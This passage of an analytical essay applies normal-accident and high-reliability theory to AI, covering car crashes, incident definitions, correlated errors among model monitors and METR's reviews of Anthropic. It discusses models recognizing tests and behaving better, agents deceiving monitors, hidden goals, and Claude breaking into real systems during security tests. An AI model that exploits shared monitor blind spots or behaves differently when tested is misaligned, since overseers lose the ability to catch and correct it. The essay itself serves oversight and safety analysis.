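Raji and Dobbe used the Uber crash as an example of unsafe exploration because the company was collecting data on public roads with software that everyone expected to fail. Uber had a way to supervise its operators, even though the crash also looked like a case of missing supervision. Managers could review how operators behaved on past trips but "rarely did so". The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe overstated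 this finding when they wrote that the NTSB had declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause.

The second car case was a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its software had not recognized. Researchers had been studying how to make learned systems that people can safely interrupt. The driver could have interrupted the Tesla at any time by braking, but was relying on it too heavily to react.

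Raji and Dobbe also objected that the 2016 paper treats harm to other people as an unwanted side effect. Sometimes a company knows about the harm and accepts it. Netflix, for example, released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and dropped a later contest after a lawsuit over privacy. Raji and Dobbe wanted affected people to have "meaningful forms of dissent" and a say in safety requirements.

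Amodei and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. They listed privacy, fairness, security and policy as related problems and wrote that they strongly supported work on them, but they aimed to find problems "ready for experimentation today". A researcher can count how many vases a simulated robot breaks under two different penalties and publish the code so that others can check the result, but can't run that kind of experiment on Uber's management. An agenda that included everything that contributes to harm would give a machine-learning student little idea of where to start.

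The Uber case partly supports both sides. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognized Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, so a technical improvement would probably have saved her. An attentive operator might have saved her too, and an operator also guards against recognition failures that engineers don't yet know they need to fix. A narrow definition therefore works well for choosing experiments but badly for investigating a death or deciding whether a company is ready to test on public roads. But Amodei and colleagues noted that people often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", so readers could easily mistake a list of five research problems for a full account of safety.

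Later writers widened the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 research agenda that added monitoring AI systems and the safety of the setting in which people use them. According to a summary on the security website OODA Loop, a 2021 policy brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner added failures of "assurance", in which people can't adequately monitor or control a running system, an idea close to Leveson's view.

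### Does the word "accident" hide responsibility?

Many people take "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame. According to Wikipedia's *Accident*, most scientists who study unintentional injuries avoid the word. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) puts "accidentally" in quotation marks when listing harms from AI. One of those harms involved an automated system in India that denied food rations to someone who then starved.

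The broader 2016 wording requires "unexpected" results, so strictly, a failure would not count as an accident if the developer expected it and released the system anyway. The paper's main definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the harm was unintended, and Leveson's explicitly allows for accidents that people expected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, also uses "accidental" to mean unintended, and adds that a system can do its assigned task well and still cause such harm.

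Unintended harm can still be somebody's fault, as when a drunk driver crashes. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm that it would have prevented and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second operator costs $80,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a fatal crash by 1 percentage point, and a court values the loss at $10 million. The precaution is worth $100,000 a year, so leaving it out is negligent. If the reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, the precaution is worth $10,000 and leaving it out isn't negligent. The case can therefore depend on what the developer knew, or should have found out, about P.

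Perrow's terms are more easily used to excuse people. In a true system accident, Perrow wrote, "no one did anything seriously wrong". A company that calls its failure a normal accident is therefore claiming that it made no serious mistakes, and investigators should ask for evidence. Perrow thought most accidents were preventable component failures, and he complained that investigators were too quick to blame operators.

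Leveson wanted investigators to put understanding ahead of blame. In 1995, an airliner flew toward mountains near Cali, Colombia, because a pilot had typed "R" instead of "ROZO". Leveson found seven plausible explanations for the error, ranging from the pilot's haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Investigators looking for someone to blame might have stopped at the pilot. After the Florida crash, Tesla stressed in its first statement that drivers must stay engaged, but the NTSB found that the car's design had let the driver disengage for long periods. Looking beyond the driver made the manufacturer's responsibility clearer in that case.

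### Incidents in current law

Lawmakers and international bodies now mostly write about "incidents", but they don't use the word in Perrow's sense of minor damage. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* compares four definitions. It reports on a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable.

| Source | What it covers |
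|---|---|
| OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries | An "incident" is harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI; a "hazard" could plausibly lead to one |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases | An "alleged harm or near-harm event" involving AI |
| European Union's AI Act | A "serious incident" is a malfunction or event that causes death or another serious harm, including violations of fundamental rights |
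| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" is a single episode of severe harm, such as a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control |

The Future Society reported that participants found such definitions "inconsistent and unclear". They disagreed about whether to include near-misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works properly, and gradual harms with no single cause, such as widespread job losses. Early warnings can be missed if the definition is narrow, or lost among trivial reports if it is broad.

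The four events are also hard to classify under these definitions. The AI Incident Database lists the CoastRunners boat as an incident, although OpenAI thought it harmless. The Uber crash would count under the first three definitions but not California's, which concerns much more general models. The OECD's definition covers the use of AI as well as its malfunction, so it could include the Dutch benefits scandal. The European definition might exclude the scandal if regulators saw it as a years-long policy rather than an event.

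If a false alarm like NORAD's came from a system that did use AI, it would count as a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under the database's. It would probably not count as a serious incident under the European definition, as long as people rejected the alarm before anyone was harmed.

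## Do complexity, coupling and redundancy explain failures of learned systems?

Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so applying his theory to AI requires judging whether AI is both. Bianchi and colleagues judged that the AI of 2022 was highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. That would put it in the same quadrant of Perrow's chart as universities. They expected the coupling to tighten and concluded, as Maas had, that a normal accident with AI would eventually happen.

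They also proposed two properties that the chart leaves out. AI is widely available, so far more groups have to run it carefully than ever had to run reactors. It is also incomplete, because developers release systems that are right only part of the time, which few people would accept from a nuclear plant.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, built a framework from Perrow's theory, high-reliability theory and open systems theory, which studies how organizations depend on their surroundings. They looked for properties that make a system prone to accidents, rather than for a single root cause. They applied the framework to household and social technology and one fictional case, and acknowledged that it still needed testing on real-world systems.

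### Is opacity the same as complexity?

Much of Bianchi and colleagues' evidence for complexity is that people can't see how models work. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out its behavior by reading them. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as identifying parts of speech and then choosing words, and engineers could check the output of each stage. Now one network does the whole job, so engineers no longer have those intermediate outputs to check.

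Opacity and interactive complexity are different properties. At Three Mile Island, engineers understood how each valve and pump worked, but the way these parts interacted surprised them. A spam filter that uses a neural network is opaque, because nobody can say exactly why it rejects a particular message, but its interactions are simple. It affects the rest of the world only by accepting or rejecting each message, and a mistake usually means a lost email.

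Opacity can also hide an ordinary error. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. People might have spotted this at once if the tool had been a short list of rules. In Perrow's terms, its poor performance in hospitals was a component failure, because one bad input explains much of it.

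Maas pointed out that opacity matters more when a model is one part of a larger system, because operators may be unable to trace a strange output to its cause. Opacity makes an unforeseen interaction harder to diagnose, but it doesn't show that one will occur. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires explaining the relevant interactions.

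### Chatbots, agents and groups of agents

Coupling depends less on the model than on what people connect it to.

| | What happens after an error | How people can add slack |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Someone reads the answer and decides whether to act on it | Check the answer against another source |
| Agent with tools | The agent may send, buy or delete something at once | Limit its tools, or require approval |
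| Many interacting agents | Other agents may act on the error before anyone sees it | Limit what agents accept from one another, or pause the whole group |

Slack helps only if people use it. Bianchi and colleagues mention a system that translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", which led to the arrest of an innocent man. Nothing forced the police to arrest him before asking someone who knew the language.

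Bianchi and colleagues suggested a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling in a car that takes spoken commands. The same idea works for agents, but it slows them down. An agent that completes a 300-step task at five seconds a step takes 25 minutes. If a person has to approve every step and needs 20 seconds for each, the task takes more than two hours. If only 10 of the steps are hard to undo and the agent asks for approval only on those, it takes about 28 minutes. A developer can therefore add a lot of safety with little delay, provided that somebody can tell in advance which steps are hard to undo.

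Coupling is harder to loosen in groups of agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) attributes "strong coupling" mainly to agents that rely on one another even when the others' actions do harm. One agent's mistake then spreads to agents that would not have made it themselves. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that such cascades become broader and harder to predict as people connect agents to outside networks and infrastructure, and that systems with few connections probably pose less severe risks.

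AI therefore has no single place on Perrow's chart. The observation that few products connect models to one another is also out of date, because agents now often work in teams. A team of agents that can change live systems without approval belongs much closer to nuclear plants on the chart than a chatbot does, even if both use the same model.

### Three monitors with one shared mistake

Redundancy is the easiest of the three concepts to test on learned systems, because researchers can run many models on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

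Suppose that three monitoring programs check an agent's actions, and each misses 1 harmful action in 100. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action with a probability of

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three. The probability becomes

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. As with Perrow's valves, adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly help. To bring the figure down to roughly 1 in 100,000, engineers would have to reduce the shared part from a tenth of the misses to about a thousandth.

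Different models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same text, and companies often adapt the same base model, so a fault in it can pass to every product built on it. Some questions also have a plausible wrong answer that several models may give.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and in a larger set of 349 models, so did those with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates how alike the models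 are, because some wrong options would tempt people too. But someone relying on three models as monitors still risks all three making the same mistake, whether the cause lies in the models or in the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

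k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With nine judges and a correlation (φ) of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

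People also share errors, though perhaps fewer than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Backups can still be useful when they share errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that 27 people had written independently to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, against 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs contained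 the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would contain them.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, which they considered strong evidence that voting is useful. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and voting almost eliminated its effect by removing mistakes that only one program made. But roughly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each and never more than 419, because voting removed almost none of the mistakes that programs shared.

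Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all five. A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly.

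Nuclear warning systems use a second source of evidence that works on a different principle, which is a better approach than adding more models. Developers of an AI agent might combine a model that reads the agent's messages with an ordinary program that checks whether the agent changed only the files it had permission to change. These checks could still fail together if someone gave the agent the wrong permissions. An agent trying to deceive its monitors would also be a harder problem than the unintentional errors in these studies.

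### Did the accident begin with the purchase?

Perrow and the high-reliability theorists mostly studied systems already in use. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials buy the software. Contractors often follow a "waterfall" process, in which they write the requirements, then design, build and test the system. Users first try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

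In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out from readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours.

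Ding found the same pattern in the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its touch-screen steering let crew at different stations take control, which caused confusion, and sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. He traced the Patriot's known trouble recognizing friendly planes, a factor in the 2003 shootdowns, to the same process. In an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, a timing error let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

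His contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software team, had developed the planning software with frequent advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several corrections within 12 hours.

Ding deliberately chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the two older theories, which makes his test harder. His best evidence is that people knew about many of the faults beforehand, so the accidents were not surprises in Perrow's sense, and that more training could not have supplied a number the screen didn't show. He accepts that the second Patriot shootdown fits Perrow's theory better. Perrow also thought that most accidents were component failures, so these cases limit the scope of his theory but do not refute it.

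There is less evidence for the remedy. Ding cites one success, which lasted 17 days, and no accidents involving software that users had helped develop. Most large systems also have a long list of known complaints, and after an accident, investigators can easily find the one that mattered. Ding's explanation seems to apply to learned systems too, since the sepsis tool's fault came from a choice of training data made long before hospitals used it.

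### Leveson's case against AI in nuclear command

Developers can rely on user feedback to find faults only where failures in use are tolerable. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, rejects development methods in which engineers start building before settling the requirements, and calls the arguments for them "nonsensical", at least for safety-critical systems. Ding concedes that continuous releases may not suit nuclear command. Both think many accidents start in the design, but Leveson wants engineers to find the faults by analysis before anyone uses the system.

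Leveson credits the absence of accidental nuclear explosions to simple mechanical safeguards that engineers could analyze thoroughly. With complex software, accidents can happen even when every part works. In one test, a Navy pilot followed instructions to fire a dummy missile at the plane ahead. An antenna was in the way, so the software, which was designed to choose the missile in the best position, fired a live one instead. She would use as little software as possible in nuclear command and no AI, because engineers have no way to show that an AI system is trustworthy enough.

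Her alternative is to list dangerous commands and look for every way the system could issue them. When analysts applied this method to American missile defenses in 2005, they found that an operator could switch off all the rules for discarding old radar tracks. One mistaken command could then have prepared a launcher to fire with no threat present.

Leveson's history is more convincing for bombs than for warning systems, whose computers caused false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, people caught these errors by checking separate sensor data. Her objection to AI still holds in 2026, because models are far more capable but still not predictable enough for this use. It applies less to AI as a design tool. Engineers could ask a model to search for dangerous commands like the one above and check each result themselves, without giving the model any part in nuclear command.

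### Software that people can test and undo

People can copy a model, test the copies repeatedly, slow it down, or replace it with an earlier version, none of which is possible with a reactor. In the interceptor experiment, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes in a million trials, which by the rule of thumb used earlier puts their failure rate below about 3 in a million. But the result applies only to inputs like those in the test, and the sepsis tool had also done well in testing. Copies also share the original's faults, and restoring an earlier version doesn't undo emails or payments the model has already sent.

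Narayanan and Kapoor use such advantages to argue for a more hopeful view than Perrow's. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which people learned to use and control over decades. They recommend automatic shutoffs, narrow permissions, reversible actions and systems that default to a safe state when they malfunction. They also expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely learn from crashes. Waymo was more cautious than Uber and Cruise, and it outlasted both of their self-driving programs.

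They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because the country that has an accident suffers most of the damage and so has a reason to prevent it. They exclude military AI from this argument and acknowledge that one agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophe before its owner went out of business.

This is a good answer to the claim that a serious accident is inevitable, because it identifies conditions under which people can learn fast enough. But their list of safeguards includes redundancy, which protects much less when the backup is a similar model. Slow adoption protects an organization only from AI it chooses to use, and in 2026 AI affected many organizations by finding flaws in software they already had.

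### The outages of November 2026

In October, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and organizations hurried to install fixes. Within a few days in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Perrow had warned that safety measures can cause failures, and the outages looked like an example.

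Only some of the evidence links the outages to security patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA outage on patching after the PHP alert, which had left some systems unable to restart. The NSA itself said only that its network had gone down during routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and neither company linked the cause to security. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them.

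Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought hurried patching was probably a major factor in the outages. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches change components that everything else depends on, and that companies install them within hours, often without full testing. He was describing a system that is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

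A simpler explanation is the number of patches. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 60 patches in a month then has about a 1 percent chance of at least one outage. With 1,200 patches, the chance rises to about 21 percent, even if the company tests each one just as carefully. To separate this effect from Perrow's, investigators would need to know whether outages per patch had also risen.

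The outages support the claim that safety fixes can cause failures, with the NSA as the clearest case. They don't show that the fixes did more harm than good, because nobody knows how many break-ins the patches prevented. Companies may not need to rush every patch. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. If defenders could predict which flaws attackers would use, they could rush about 1 patch in 70 and test the rest properly.

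## Can AI developers be run as high-reliability organizations?

Limits on what AI software may do still depend on the people who set them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that where AI could cause a catastrophe, the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organization. He took five habits of such organizations from the research that began with the Berkeley studies. Their members treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, seek several explanations for an odd event, keep a few people watching the whole operation, practice improvising, and let anyone halt the work.

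Dietterich wanted designers to build the same habits into AI systems, for instance by combining diverse models. He also thought nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it cannot be highly reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 wanted people, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. Dietterich could imagine the police managing this by having a person check every alarm, but not when an officer with a face-recognizing body camera is confronting someone believed to be armed.

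His most debatable suggestion was that AI should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and halt operations when it finds them. A company that is still testing whether its models are trustworthy can't safely rely on one to supervise its staff.

Dietterich's examples were mostly organizations that use AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) drew on the same research, and by 2026 outsiders were examining the companies that build the most capable models. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Anthropic therefore resembles Sagan's "tough test". If it falls short of the high-reliability conditions, less careful developers probably do too.

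### Does safety come before output?

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models, Anthropic used to treat safety as a fixed limit, as the carriers' officers did. According to Mowshowitz's summary of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, the third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk.

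Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model and strong safeguards against biological weapons. He argues more broadly that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if its models are among the best. This may be true, but it makes speed a safety goal, whereas a carrier captain can wait for a clear deck without worrying that other navies will become more reckless.

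Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with their models. These slowdowns are evidence that AI developers sometimes put safety first. It would be stronger evidence if a company often delayed profitable work before anything had gone wrong.

Some employees judged their companies more harshly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing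 of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

People who resign in protest are unusually dissatisfied, so two resignations can't show how many colleagues agree. But Robinson's job must have given him a close view of how OpenAI assembled its evidence on safety, and employees who stay may keep quiet to protect their careers. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either, since a company can slow down occasionally and still have a poor culture.

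In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Staff who leave can warn the public by doing so, but their companies then lose the people most likely to raise an alarm internally.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's best-known outside checker is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had on July 15. It concluded that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

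Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with this as a best guess when METR published their review in October. They did so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models the right goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had kept out of the public version.

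The nuclear record has the same difficulty, since it was partly luck that the 1962 Vandenberg test launch caused no alarm. A good outcome is evidence of good organization only if the organization's own safeguards produced it.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is

(chance that a model attempts something catastrophic) × (chance that it is capable enough) × (chance that the safeguards fail).

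With values of 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the result is 0.05 percent. If better models raise the middle number to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5 percent, or fifty times as high. To bring it back to 0.05 percent, the company would need safeguards that fail only 1 percent of the time. Its accident record up to that point would probably look perfect with or without those safeguards.

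### How independent are the outside checks?

METR's October review was itself a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff could use internal tools from October 15 almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

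The effects were mixed in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public *Risk Report* had put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An independent check should test a company's claims in this way, and METR had done so before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

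But readers could not check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Commercial secrecy can therefore prevent learning, as military secrecy did in Sagan's cases.

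SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

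The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator. Friendship alone doesn't necessarily undermine a check, since the sailors who listened for wrong cable settings were shipmates of the crews they checked. But a wrong setting is easy to recognize, while sympathy can much more easily influence a judgment about whether a model might have hidden goals.

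### Who can stop the work?

Any sailor on a carrier's deck can stop flight operations. METR's evaluators can publish a warning, but the company decides whether to stop. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's second set of rules, its "frontier compliance framework", has no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally. The companies themselves decided on the slowdowns that Cotra mentions, so these don't show whether an ordinary engineer could halt a training run.

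If every employee can halt a training run, some will do so by mistake. If 1,000 employees each did so once in 1,000 weeks on average, there would be at least one mistaken halt in about 63 percent of weeks. Like an aircraft carrier, a developer can tolerate such mistakes, because engineers can save copies of a model during training and resume from the latest one. A mistaken halt would waste time and leave computers idle, but little of the work would be lost. But time matters a great deal to a company in a race, so managers may discourage halts even when they are technically easy.

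### Practice on a task that keeps changing

The carriers' crews became reliable partly by repeating nearly the same task many times. AI developers have no comparable task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. When METR published its October review, the models it covered were already more than three months out of date.

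Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on experience with its earlier models. That is reasonable if each model resembles the last, but the *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may change suddenly as they grow. It also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, as if a carrier's crew could practice only with pilots who were being unusually careful.

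Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An AI developer's staff can therefore drill constantly without knowing whether they are practicing the right thing.

Experience after release helps fill the gap. METR (2026) drew part of its confidence in reviewing Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, from the model's already being in public use. This is fair evidence about that model, but it came too late to inform the decision to release it.

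### What auditors and safety teams could supply

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to dates, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

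An internal team can watch the work every day and notice small anomalies that an outside auditor would miss, but it reports to the managers whose schedule it may need to delay. An outside auditor could apply some of the external pressure that led to safety improvements in Sagan's cases, and could compare a company's public statements with its private records, as METR did.

Neither can supply a standard that doesn't exist yet. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also set its own standards. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor might confirm that a company followed all its own rules, even if those rules left out the main danger.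 *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear operators and regulators had formal compliance procedures that let serious safety problems persist.

The accord might still have legal effects. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although most tugboats didn't carry one. If outside audits come to seem reasonable, a developer that skips them could find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

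### No single command, and millions of users

The American government could end airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, but nobody has comparable authority over all AI developers. If one company stops a dangerous practice, its competitors can continue and may gain customers by doing so. Nuclear commanders also had rivals, but they didn't lose their budgets to rivals who loaded bombers faster.

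A nuclear command also chooses and trains everyone who handles its weapons, which helps it build the shared culture that high-reliability organizations depend on. An AI developer can build such a culture among its staff, but not among millions of customers, who have their own purposes and may connect a model to systems the developer has never seen. Even a developer as disciplined as an aircraft carrier's crew would therefore control only some of the conditions in which its model is used.

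### Advantages that nuclear commanders lacked

AI developers can keep better records than investigators of nuclear accidents had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Investigators could read exactly what the model did at each step, whereas Sagan had to rely on files that officers had sometimes altered.

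Records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside check thus led to a discovery before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million. Reading these at one per minute would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so the company had Claude review them. Claude found no other incident as serious, but a model reviewing the work of similar models may share their blind spots.

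Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a few customers whose use they can watch closely, and fix problems before millions of people depend on it. The Strategic Air Command could not try its war plan in real use on a small scale first.

A developer can also choose not to release a model. Anthropic delayed Mythos at some cost, and in July only its own staff could use its most capable model. But an unreleased model can still be dangerous if staff let it write code or run experiments with wide permissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of this risk in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If a model might act against its developer, the first important deployment decision is whether to let the company's own engineers use it.

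## Can near-misses make trial and error safe?

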